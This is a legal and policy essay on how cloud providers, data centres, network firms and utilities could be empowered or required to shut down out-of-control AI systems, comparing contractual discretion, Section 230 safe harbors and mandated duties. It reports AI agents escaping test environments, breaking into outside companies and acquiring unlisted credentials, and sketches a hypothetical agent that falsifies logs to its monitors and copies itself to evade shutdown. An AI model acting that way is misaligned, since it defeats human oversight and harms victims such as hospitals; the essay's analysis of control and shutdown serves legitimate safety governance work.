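# Safe harbors, emergency orders and infrastructure duties: how law could formalize private power to shut down AI systems

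## What infrastructure firms can switch off, and three ways the law can treat that power

Infrastructure firms supply the chips, servers, buildings, network links and electricity that AI systems run on. They include cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, which rent out computing by the hour; colocation data centres, which rent space, cooling and power to customers who bring their own machines; network operators; electric utilities; and chipmakers such as Nvidia. They differ from developers, which train models and usually control their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and from deployers, which run their own or licensed models. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, trains models, sells services built on them and rents out cloud computing.

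An infrastructure firm can stop an AI system by cutting off its computing, network access, credentials or power. A temporary cut-off is a suspension, and cloud providers routinely suspend customers for unpaid bills or for sending spam. A newer question is what these firms may or must do when an operator loses control of its own software. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had escaped its test environment, reached the open internet and broken into systems at the machine-learning company Hugging Face, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found three incidents since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Each developer was testing its own models and so had both a reason and the means to stop them, but infrastructure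 firms matter most when no company is in that position.

The danger is usually called loss of control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, defines it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended, potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition comes from a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The definition excludes deliberate misuse by a person and ordinary breakdowns. Colgan and colleagues point out that in both of those cases an authority can order an owner to act.

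A legislature has roughly three ways to treat infrastructure firms' power to suspend AI systems. It can leave the decision to the firms. It can shield firms that suspend in good faith from lawsuits, much as 47 U.S.C. 230(c)(2), the Good Samaritan clause of American internet law, shields online services that restrict material they consider objectionable. Or it can require firms to prepare for a shutdown and to carry one out when the government orders it. Which of these makes sense depends first on what each firm can physically do.

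### Who can stop what

Colgan and colleagues order the possible responses to an out-of-control system in six steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive.

| Rung | Step | Who takes it | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network cut-off, revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or tokens that no human knows about |
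| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is itself compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Forced network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties hold the network paths, one missed path is enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
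| 6 | Disconnection from the electric grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computing abroad |

A developer that serves the model from its own account has the most exact tool, because it can stop answering requests and leave everything else in the data centre running. But this and every later option depend on someone noticing the problem first, and monitoring is still patchy. Under the procedure that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident, an automated monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI says this monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, though the company is judging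 its own system in hindsight. Anthropic's published figures show that in ten trials on 40 simulated attacks, its monitoring missed the same 20 every time and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed these attacks specially to test the monitor, so the results do not give a detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour.

A cloud provider can stop a customer's machines, close the account or revoke its credentials, the keys and tokens that software uses to prove it may access a service. Revoking credentials can be nearly as precise as using the developer's own switch. In IT Brew's article, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advised customers to give every agent on Amazon's Bedrock platform its own identity, so that they can revoke one agent's access without affecting the rest. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that works on the same principle and can halt one request,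 one session, one agent or a whole company account. The method only works on credentials that somebody has listed, and Colgan and colleagues report signs that agents in testing have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

The provider also sees little of what its customers do. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) noted in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that data-centre operators know the number and type of chips a customer uses, when it uses them, and how much internet traffic passes through. An operator can often use this information to tell whether a customer is training a model or serving one, because a model in service needs a constant flow of traffic. But it could hardly tell an authorised security test from an extortion campaign without an outside complaint or access to the customer's data, which most customers don't want it to have.

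A colocation operator knows even less, since the machines belong to the tenant. It can act only physically, by locking the door, disconnecting the cable or cutting the circuit that feeds the cabinets. Shutting down one tenant's cabinets mostly affects that tenant, while shutting down the facility stops every business in the building. A large site connects to several transit providers, which carry traffic between networks, and internet exchanges, where networks meet, so no single firm can isolate it by refusing to carry its traffic. Even a successful network cut leaves the system running, though it can't be reached from outside.

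Cutting off electricity is among the weakest ways to shut down an AI system, because data centres keep generators so that they can run without the grid. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, citing Virginia's environmental agency, describes a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 after which data centres ran on backup power for several days. Gottlieb is a blogger, but Colgan and colleagues also found two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after their grid connection failed. Some sites will hardly need the grid at all. Anthropic is putting $3.4 billion into on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, and a utility cannot switch off a turbine that its customer owns.

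Existing powers over data-centre electricity are meant to relieve the grid, not to shut down computers. In January 2026 the US Energy Secretary authorised PJM, the country's largest grid operator, to direct data centres to switch on their backup generators during a cold snap, as Bloomberg's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026) reported. Such an order leaves the computers running. Contracts serve the same purpose. OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, is expected to draw about 3,200 megawatts, and NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026) describes a commitment to give up to 1,000 of them back when Georgia Power faces high demand. The campus would keep more than two thirds of its supply, and the reduction would not depend on what the computers were doing.

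A sudden cut can also harm other users of the grid. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, describes an event in Virginia in which more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand dropped off, and treats it as exposing a gap in the reliability rules. A utility that disconnected a campus of that size would have to consider the effect on the rest of the system.

Chipmakers come last because they usually have little operational control over chips they have already sold. Nvidia can decline new orders and governments can restrict exports, but a chip already in a customer's rack runs without its maker's permission. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would need a valid licence to operate. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against determined attempts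 to bypass them. In September 2026 Nvidia launched Sentry, a product meant to monitor and quarantine agents at the hardware level. IT Brew counts it among the defences available to a company's own IT staff, which is different from Nvidia being able to shut down chips remotely.

Interventions further upstream, towards the chips, are blunter, which *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists among the factors that should shape AI legislation. The firms furthest from the model can do the most collateral damage and know the least about whether that damage is justified.

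### A system that its developer cannot stop

The first three rungs should be enough for most incidents. Colgan and colleagues name four conditions under which they are not: the developer is unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons; the developer is unable to act; the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer; or people cannot agree quickly enough that control is gone. Even if each condition is unlikely, their probabilities should not be multiplied as if they were independent, because a capable system could cause several of them itself by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order the shutdown, or by feeding them false monitoring data.

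At the other extreme, in an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might ignore legal obstacles. The law matters most between these extremes, and the white paper gives a hypothetical example. A developer licenses a frontier model to a mid-sized firm for private use, keeping the weights closed. The firm fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own material) into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the finished agent or the hardware, so rung 3 fails.

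Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship until no complete list of its access exists, so rung 2 fails. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. Rung 1 has also failed, because the agent feeds falsified logs to the firm's own monitoring, which shows nothing.

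No such incident is on record, and the case is built so that the early rungs fail, but its separate parts are more ordinary. Companies do license models and run them in rented space. Serving a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could host such an agent are smaller, more numerous and harder to notice than the large training campuses. Once the early rungs fail, only a colocation operator, some network firms and a utility remain. The operator's only customer involved is a firm that pays its bills and sincerely believes that nothing is wrong.

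### A liberty, an immunity and a duty

The three options are easy to confuse because lawyers use the word "right" for several different things. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) sorted these into eight terms. He set the terms out in pairs because he thought formal definitions of them were "always unsatisfactory, if not altogether useless" (*Hohfeld on Rights*, an extract hosted by the University of Hong Kong's philosophy department).

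- *Right and duty.* If a tenant owes rent, the landlord has a right to it and the tenant has a duty to pay. These are the two ends of one relation.
- *Privilege and no-right.* A privilege, which later writers mostly call a liberty, is the absence of a duty to refrain. Someone at liberty to cross a field owes the owner no duty to stay out, and the owner has no right that they do.
- *Power and liability.* A power is the ability to change another person's legal position, as the holder of an option can bind the seller to a sale. The person exposed to it has a "liability", which in Hohfeld's sense does not mean owing damages.
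- *Immunity and disability.* Someone has an immunity when another person lacks the power to change their position. That lack is the other person's disability.

Discretion is a liberty, meaning that the firm has no duty to its customer to keep the machines running unless its contract, its tariff (the published terms on which a utility sells) or the general law requires it. The firm is also free to do nothing, because the hospital in the Brown case has no right to have the data centre act.

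A safe harbor adds an immunity for the provider. Ordinarily, a customer whose service is wrongfully suspended has the power to sue the provider for its losses. A safe harbor removes that power if certain conditions are met, typically that the provider acted in good faith. It does not necessarily make the suspension rightful. If a statute bars only damages, the suspension may still be a breach of contract, and the customer may still be free to leave or to ask a judge to order the service restored.

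A mandate gives the firm a duty and the state a power. An official with authority to issue an emergency order can use it to impose a new duty to suspend. Standing duties, such as keeping a tested ability to shut down, apply without an order. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would impose a standing duty on the developers of the most powerful systems.

Suppose that a hospital traces an intrusion to the leased cabinets in the Brown case and calls the colocation operator at two in the morning. The operator cuts the cabinets off for six hours, but the hospital then finds that the traffic came from a security test ordered by its own parent company. Whether the operator was allowed to do this depends on its contract with the tenant. A safe harbor would protect the operator from a claim for the tenant's lost revenue, which might otherwise succeed if the contract is vague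 and a court reads it against the operator. Now suppose that a different operator received the same call, that the intrusion was real, and that the operator did nothing until office hours. Only a duty to act would affect this operator, because neither a broad suspension clause nor a safe harbor requires it to cut anyone off.

A legislature worried that firms will be too timid to shut down AI systems needs a different statute from one worried that firms won't care enough to do so. A legislature can also combine these options. A firm ordered to suspend service may still be sued by the customer it cut off, unless the statute that creates the duty also grants immunity for obeying.

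### What a shutdown cannot reach

All of this assumes that the system stays where it is. Colgan and colleagues concede that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and that disconnection is unlikely to work on an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Shutting down such an agent therefore depends on detecting it, deciding to act and cutting it off before it copies itself. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) stresses that getting a court order to disconnect could take long enough for the agent to do so. Legal rules can't slow the copying, but discretion and safe harbors can speed up the decision, and standing duties could also speed up detection and disconnection.

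Openly released weights raise the same problem even when no model has escaped. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run them, so a provider that suspends one user stops only that user. AI systems can also run on computing outside US jurisdiction, as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, noted in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*. She expected emergency shutdowns to help "to some extent, but not completely". Even within the US, authorities may not know where to look, because no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them, according to The Future Society, a policy organisation.

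*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control is "extremely costly" and those where it is "impossible". Suspension by infrastructure firms applies only to the first group, and only when the hardware is identifiable, within the country's jurisdiction and the only place the system is running. For the second group, Gruetzemacher recommends investing beforehand in resilience, so that an uncontrolled system has less to attack. Vermeer, in a RAND paper on a rogue AI that has already spread around the world, explored three countermeasures: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools built to fight it. No cloud contract covers the first two, and a safe harbor is unlikely to cover them either.

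## Leaving the decision to the firm

If a cloud provider suspects that a customer's AI agent is attacking other organisations, its contract with the customer largely determines whether it may cut the agent off. The three largest American providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, reserve wide rights to suspend customers and limit what a wrongly suspended customer can recover. They do not promise outsiders that they will use those rights. Electric utilities have far less freedom, because they owe their customers service and may disconnect them only for reasons listed in published rules.

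### What the cloud contracts allow

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has the broadest clause. The customer agreement that AWS (2026) updated in June lets it suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services "or any third party". A hospital under attack is a third party even if it has never dealt with Amazon. AWS may also suspend a use that could expose it or anyone else to liability. Both grounds concern risk, so AWS does not have to show the agent has already done damage. But its determination must be reasonable, and the agreement does not define how much evidence that takes. An anonymous tip might not be enough, but a call from the hospital's security staff, with logs that match the customer's outgoing traffic, probably would be.

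The notice requirement barely slows this down. AWS can give notice by email, and the notice takes effect when AWS sends it, whether or not the customer reads it.

Microsoft's acceptable use policy forbids customers to try to gain unauthorised access to any service, device, account or network, or to disrupt one. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network plainly violates this. Microsoft's terms for online services let it suspend customers for violating the policy, but the general clause does not mention suspected violations. For its own AI services, Microsoft needs only "a reasonable basis to believe" that the customer is breaking the rules. It therefore has clearer authority to act on suspicion against a customer who uses one of its hosted AI services than against one who rents ordinary machines on Azure, its cloud platform, and runs another company's model on them. The difference may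 be small in practice, since Microsoft makes the first judgment about whether a violation has occurred.

Google's terms changed several times in 2026. An earlier version, which appears to predate October 2025, gave Google Cloud customers 24 hours to correct a violation of the acceptable use policy before Google suspended them. Google could suspend a customer immediately to protect its own services, its infrastructure or its other customers, but this exception did not cover outside parties such as a hospital. Another clause allowed immediate suspension for breach of a list of restrictions, which included any use that violated the acceptable use policy. Read literally, this clause made the 24-hour period optional. A suspended customer would reply that this reading leaves the 24-hour rule with almost no effect, and courts generally try to avoid such readings.

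| Provider | What it must conclude before suspending over an attack on an outsider | Notice | Limit on damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | The use poses a security risk to a third party | Suspension can start as soon as AWS sends notice | 12 months' fees for the service concerned, no lost profits |
| Microsoft | The customer violated the policy, or, for Microsoft's AI services, probably did | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act at once | 12 months' fees, direct damages only |
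| Google Cloud (earlier terms) | The use violates the policy | 24 hours to correct it, with a disputed route to immediate suspension | 12 months' fees, no lost profits |

The limit shown for Microsoft comes from its subscription agreement dated March 2019, which it still posts for customers who sign up online. A large customer may have negotiated a different limit.

A customer might object that it never used the service to attack anybody, because the agent acted against its instructions. AWS has mostly ruled out this argument by making customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, authorised or not. Microsoft makes customers responsible for the use of any agent they build with its AI services. Google extended its list of forbidden uses to "AI Agents" in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that publishes machine-written summaries of changes to companies' terms.

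These contracts also limit what the provider pays for a false alarm. Suppose the tenant whose authorised security test alarmed a hospital had rented from AWS instead of a colocation operator, and AWS cut it off for the same six hours. Most of the tenant's loss would be revenue, and AWS excludes liability for lost revenue and for the unavailability of its services. Any remaining claim could not exceed what the tenant had paid for the affected services over the previous 12 months. AWS could also bill the tenant for any fees the tenant incurred during the suspension.

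A statutory safe harbor would therefore give AWS little extra protection against claims from an ordinary customer. It would add more against a very large customer, because the cap on liability rises with spending. A developer that pays a provider $2 billion a year could in principle claim up to $2 billion in direct damages. A safe harbor could also matter in the European Union, where AWS does not apply its caps to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It would matter most to a colocation operator whose contract is vague and has no liability cap.

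Outsiders have almost no claim against the provider, whether it fails to suspend a customer or suspends one by mistake. The AWS agreement creates no rights for third parties, so a hospital could not use it to sue AWS for failing to suspend an attacker. American negligence law also does not generally require a company to control someone else's conduct unless the two have a special relationship. If AWS suspended a software firm by mistake and a clinic lost access to its patient records for a day, the clinic would have no contract with AWS to sue under. Microsoft goes further and warns customers not to rely on its services where an interruption could kill or seriously injure someone, unless they have designed their systems to stay safe when the service fails. It also requires customers to cover any claims that arise from such uses.

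The disruption a suspension causes depends partly on how narrow it is. Microsoft commits to suspending only as far as reasonably necessary. When Google suspends a project, it shuts down the running workloads, cuts off users' access and emails the owner, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. A company that runs its AI agent and its payroll in one project would lose both. Google promises on a help page to reply to appeals within two business days, which is slow for a business that it has shut down by mistake.

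### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

The best-known court test of a cloud suspension involved Parler, a social network that was popular on the American right and ran on AWS. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend the account at the end of the next day. AWS said that it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts encouraging violence over the preceding weeks, and that Parler had no effective way of removing such posts. The site went offline as announced.

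Parler sued in federal court in Seattle and asked for an order restoring its service. It claimed that Amazon had violated antitrust law by conspiring with Twitter, a Parler competitor and AWS customer. It also claimed that AWS had broken the contract by not allowing 30 days to fix the problem, and had unlawfully interfered with Parler's business relationships.

Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the order on 21 January. She found hardly any evidence of an agreement between Amazon and Twitter. She held that the 30-day period governed only one route to termination, and that other clauses let AWS suspend or terminate a customer at once. Parler did not deny that it had violated the acceptable use policy. The interference claim failed too, because AWS appeared only to have exercised its contractual rights. She also rejected the suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent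 content. Parler returned in mid-February with another host, after about five weeks offline. In March it dropped the federal case and filed a new one in Washington's state courts.

The ruling is encouraging for a provider that wants to suspend an AI system. AWS's agreement still allows it to act either after a 30-day cure period or immediately. But the judge was ruling on a preliminary order, so she decided only that Parler was unlikely to win, and Parler had largely conceded the facts. The posts were public, so AWS could read them and show them to the court. A company accused of hosting a rogue agent would probably deny it, and its provider might have only a victim's complaint and some traffic records. The dispute might also never reach a judge, because AWS now sends disputes with American customers to arbitration, although the arbitrator can order it to restore service.

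### Utilities and the duty to serve

An electric utility cannot drop a customer as easily as a cloud provider can. In most of the United States, the state gives a utility a monopoly over the wires in its territory, and in return the utility must serve everyone there who pays the approved rates and follows the rules. It also must not discriminate unjustly between customers. Lawyers call this the duty to serve. AWS and Google have no comparable duty, and under their standard terms either can end a cloud customer's contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

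The utility's tariff, which the state's utility commission approves, sets the rules for disconnection. It typically allows disconnection for unpaid bills, stolen power, dangerous wiring, or equipment that disturbs the supply to other customers. A data centre that pays on time and draws current normally does not give the utility a reason to disconnect it, whatever its computers are doing. A utility could argue that an agent attacking hospitals makes the site's use of electricity "unsafe", but such language concerns fires and electric shocks, so the utility would be relying on a strained reading that might be rejected. The customer would also usually be the data-centre operator and not the tenant running the agent, so the utility would have to cut off the operator for a tenant's actions.

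California's courts faced a similar problem with telephones. The state's utility commission required telephone companies to disconnect a subscriber when police told them the line was being used illegally, often for bookmaking. In *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966), the California Supreme Court held that this procedure violated due process. Police first had to persuade an impartial tribunal that they had probable cause, much as they would for a search warrant, and the subscriber had to have a prompt chance to contest the cut-off afterwards. The decision constrained a procedure imposed by the state, so it would not bind a cloud provider acting on its own contract. Still, it shows that the law can treat the same suspicion very differently, since AWS may act on its own reasonable view of a risk, while California's telephone companies had to wait for an official to examine the evidence.

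### California's wildfire shutoffs

Utilities sometimes cut power on their own judgment, and California has the most experience with this. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) serves most of the northern half of the state. Its equipment started the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, and the company filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing about $30 billion in potential wildfire liability. That autumn it repeatedly switched off power lines when dry winds were forecast, so that a broken line could not start another fire.

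On 9 October PG&E began cutting power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses, or roughly two million people. A second round in late October reached more than 900,000 homes and businesses. Food spoiled, shops closed, mobile phone towers lost power, and people who relied on electric medical equipment had to find somewhere else to go. PG&E's website failed during the first shutoff, when customers needed to check whether they would lose power.

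PG&E decided when and where to cut power, but its regulator had set conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission recognised in 2012 that electric utilities may shut off power to protect public safety. In 2018 it extended rules to all the large private utilities, requiring them to warn customers where feasible, limit the harm, and report afterwards on why each shutoff had been necessary. The commission reviewed PG&E's 2019 shutoffs and in 2021 penalised the company $106 million, mainly for failures of notice and communication, but it let PG&E keep the power to shut off lines.

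PG&E's October shutoffs cut power to a great many people who were in no danger, and they still did not remove the risk of fire. Inspectors afterward found many places where wind had damaged lines that could have started fires if they had been live. But on 23 October the Kincade Fire started in Sonoma County, where PG&E had cut the local distribution lines and left a high-voltage transmission line running. State investigators later traced the fire to that transmission line.

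In the resulting lawsuit, *Gantner v. PG&E*, Anthony Gantner sought up to $2.5 billion on behalf of a proposed class of customers who had lost power. He argued that the shutoffs were necessary only because PG&E had negligently maintained its grid for years, not that PG&E should have left the lines on.

The California Supreme Court ruled against him in November 2023. State law bars courts from awarding damages if doing so would interfere with the utility commission's work. The justices applied an established three-part test, asking whether the commission had authority to make policy on the subject, whether it had used that authority, and whether the lawsuit would hinder the policy. The commission's policy was to weigh the benefits of shutoffs against their harms, and the court reasoned that the threat of enormous damages would distort that balance by pushing utilities to leave the power on.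 A federal appeals court had also asked whether PG&E was protected by its tariff, which reserves the right to interrupt service for safety, in the company's "sole opinion", without liability to customers. The California court did not answer that question because its first answer had already decided the case.

PG&E therefore had discretion and substantial protection from its customers' claims, but in exchange it had to follow published rules and submit to review by an agency that could fine it. The cloud providers have the discretion and, through their contracts, much of the protection, but no regulator reviews their suspensions afterwards.

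PG&E and a cloud provider also have opposite incentives. California can hold a utility liable for fires its equipment starts even if the utility was not careless, so PG&E had a strong reason to cut off too much power. A cloud provider faces little liability for what a customer's agent does to strangers, and may lose the customer if it shuts the agent down. California's experience therefore suggests, at most, that private firms will shut things off readily when they would otherwise have to pay for the damage.

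### Whether firms would act

The argument for leaving the decision to infrastructure firms is that they can act within minutes, they know their own systems better than any official does, and the government would need no new power over private computing. Each claim is partly right.

The contracts cause little delay, and nothing in them requires a provider to seek a court order before acting. Identifying what to stop is harder. OpenAI was free to shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it first had to learn that they were its own. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage of it, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, and it then moved to contain them. A cloud provider, one step further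 from the agents, would have had even less information about the source of the attack.

This weakens the claim about knowledge as well. AWS promises not to access customers' content except to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law. Neither exception clearly covers looking inside a customer's machines because an outsider has complained. Google Cloud has more freedom under the earlier version of its terms, which allows it to review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible violation. Providers' routine checks are narrower. The examples of abuse that Google Cloud gives its customers include compromised credentials, malware, phishing and cryptocurrency activity. An agent that steals passwords might trigger an alert, but one that sends invoices for fictitious consulting work would look like an ordinary business.

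A dispute over Microsoft's work for the Israeli military shows that a provider can find enough evidence to act without reading its customer's data, and can be willing to cut off an important customer. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a review and said that it had not looked at the customer's content. It relied on its own business records, including records of how much storage the customer was using in the Netherlands. In late September it disabled some of the unit's services. But the first information came from journalists, and Microsoft disabled the services about seven weeks after their report.

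Colgan and colleagues imagine an agent on leased machines that feeds its operator false logs. Complaints would probably come from the agent's victims. The provider could easily put one complaint about a paying customer down to a misunderstanding, but it would find twenty that point to the same server cabinets much harder to dismiss. It could respond well before all of the few hundred organisations had been breached if it collected such complaints in one place and gave somebody the authority to act on them at night, steps its contract allows but does not require.

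Willingness is hardest to judge because the public record consists mostly of cases in which a provider acted. AWS cut off Parler during a national crisis, when keeping it as a customer would have been embarrassing, and Parler was small by Amazon's standards. By contrast, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024, and Anthropic trains and runs many of its models on AWS. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025. A provider that suspended a leading AI developer in which it had invested would be shutting down a major customer and damaging its own investment, on evidence the customer might well dispute.

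Lost fees during a brief suspension matter less. AWS's standard terms allow it to bill for charges a customer incurs while suspended, so a mistaken six-hour cut-off might cost it little direct revenue. However, the customer could move its work to a competitor, and other customers could start to worry about their own accounts. Beyond avoiding bad publicity, the provider gains little from preventing harm to a hospital it has never dealt with. A firm weighing only its own interests would therefore wait for more certainty than the hospital would want, and how much more depends on the size of these losses.

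Some firms would still act, because their staff care about the harm, because they fear being blamed, or because the same agent might attack them next. Security teams at cloud providers suspend accounts that send malware every day, and usually neither side has much at stake, so a rule that relies on discretion will probably work for most small customers. It is less dependable when the customer is large, the evidence is ambiguous and the victim is outside the provider's network. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if firms do not act voluntarily in such cases, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts.

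The last claim, that discretion creates no new state power, is true of formal powers, but officials can still make informal requests. In December 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks a day after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff had contacted the company about it. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had breached its terms. Today AWS may terminate a customer's contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". An official with no legal power to order a shutdown could therefore request one by phone, and AWS would have a contractual right to comply. The customer might never learn about the call, and the official would not have had to show a judge any evidence.

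## Section 230's Good Samaritan clause and whether it already covers suspending an AI system

Since 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has shielded online services that block material they object to, and a cloud provider could invoke it if the owner of a suspended AI agent sued. No reported decision seems to have applied it to an AI agent yet. Under existing cases, the provider would have a good argument if it had deleted the agent's malware or blocked its attacks, but a much less certain one if it had switched off the machines the agent ran on. An electric utility would have almost no argument for protection under Section 230.

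### Why Congress passed it

In 1991 a federal court in New York held, in *Cubby v. CompuServe*, that an online service that did not review its customers' posts was not responsible for them. Four years later a New York state judge reached the opposite result in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. Someone had posted anonymous accusations against Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, on a bulletin board run by the online service Prodigy, and the firm sued for libel. Prodigy moderated its boards with written guidelines, software that scanned posts, and "Board Leaders" who enforced the rules. The judge agreed that bulletin boards generally resemble bookstores and libraries, but ruled that Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had made it a publisher, according to the text of the ruling at Issues in Internet Law.

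A service that checked nothing was therefore safer than one that checked and missed something. Stratton Oakmont, which had asked for $200 million, dropped its suit that October and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to overturn the ruling, according to *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1995). By then Congress had taken up the problem. Representative Chris Cox warned that the ruling discouraged companies from supplying the filters that parents wanted. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 along with a ban on online indecency, which the Supreme Court struck down a year later.

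A cloud provider could face a version of Prodigy's problem today. If it monitors its customers for rogue agents and misses one, the victims might argue that monitoring made it responsible for the harm. Customers it cuts off might also sue over the suspension. Section 230 deals with these two kinds of claim in separate provisions.

### What each provision protects

Section 230 is titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. Under subsection (c)(1), nobody may treat an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. This provision reversed the Prodigy ruling and mainly helps services that leave harmful posts up.

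Part (A) of subsection (c)(2), the Good Samaritan clause in its strict sense, protects a service for any action "voluntarily taken in good faith" to limit access to, or the availability of, material it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", among other things. Part (B) protects giving others "the technical means" to block such material, which is how the law covers makers of antivirus software.

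Suppose an AI agent on rented servers breaks into a hospital's network, and the cloud provider shuts the agent down. If the hospital sued over the break-in, the provider might invoke (c)(1), but it would have to show that the claim was really about publishing. If the agent's owner sued over the shutdown, the provider would invoke (c)(2)(A). A security company that had sold the hospital a filter against the agent would rely on (c)(2)(B).

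In practice the provisions overlap. Courts often treat withdrawing other people's content as part of a publisher's work, so a service can try to defend a removal under (c)(1), which doesn't require it to show good faith. Infrastructure firms may find this defense harder to use. In August 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island refused (c)(1) protection to the company behind an anonymous police tip line, partly because it never reviewed the tips and so was not acting as a publisher. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, calls this clearly wrong, because the law protects passive conduits as fully as web hosts. If other courts followed this ruling, a firm would lose protection because it never looks at its customers' content, roughly the reverse of what happened to Prodigy.

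For AI, Section 230(c)(2)(A) has an advantage over (c)(1) because it does not require that the material come from someone else. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued at a Senate hearing in March 2026 that AI products fall outside Section 230 because they generate content rather than merely host it. That is a serious argument under (c)(1), but it matters much less under (c)(2)(A). If Microsoft suspends an agent that runs on a model Microsoft hosts, no court has to decide whether the agent's output belongs to the customer or to Microsoft.

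Section 230 also does not limit communications-privacy law. It might protect a provider from liability for suspending an agent, but not for unlawfully reading the customer's messages to decide whether to suspend it.

### Applying the clause to a cloud provider

The defendant must be a provider or user of an "interactive computer service", roughly an information service or system that gives multiple users access to a server. The leading case is *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), from the Ninth Circuit. That federal appeals court covers California, Washington and other western states, including the headquarters of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Zango gave free videos and games to people who installed its advertising software. Kaspersky's security program classed that software as malware and, according to Zango, blocked it even after users clicked "Allow".

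The judges held that Kaspersky qualified because its customers' computers fetched new malware definitions from its servers. A company that rents out servers qualifies far more easily. So does a network operator, since the definition expressly includes services that provide internet access. A colocation operator is a harder case. It probably qualifies if it sells its tenants a network connection, but it looks more like a landlord if it supplies only a locked room, cooling and power.

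The action must be voluntary, as it is when a provider decides for itself to stop an agent. In a 2024 case against Meta, quoted in Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?*, the Ninth Circuit described Section 230 as letting providers choose whether to suppress speech without risking costly litigation. A provider that obeys a binding order makes no such choice, so it would almost certainly need protection from some other law. If an official makes an informal request and the provider then reviews the evidence and decides for itself, the suspension is probably still voluntary, though the customer could argue otherwise if the official threatened the provider.

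Good faith is harder to interpret because the statute does not define it. *Zango* doesn't help, because the court decided that case under part (B), which does not mention good faith. The closest guidance comes from the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), a dispute between two sellers of security software. For eight years neither company had flagged the other's products as a threat. In late 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria to include programs that users did not seem to like, and it immediately began flagging Enigma's two most popular programs. Enigma said the new criteria were a pretext for taking its customers.

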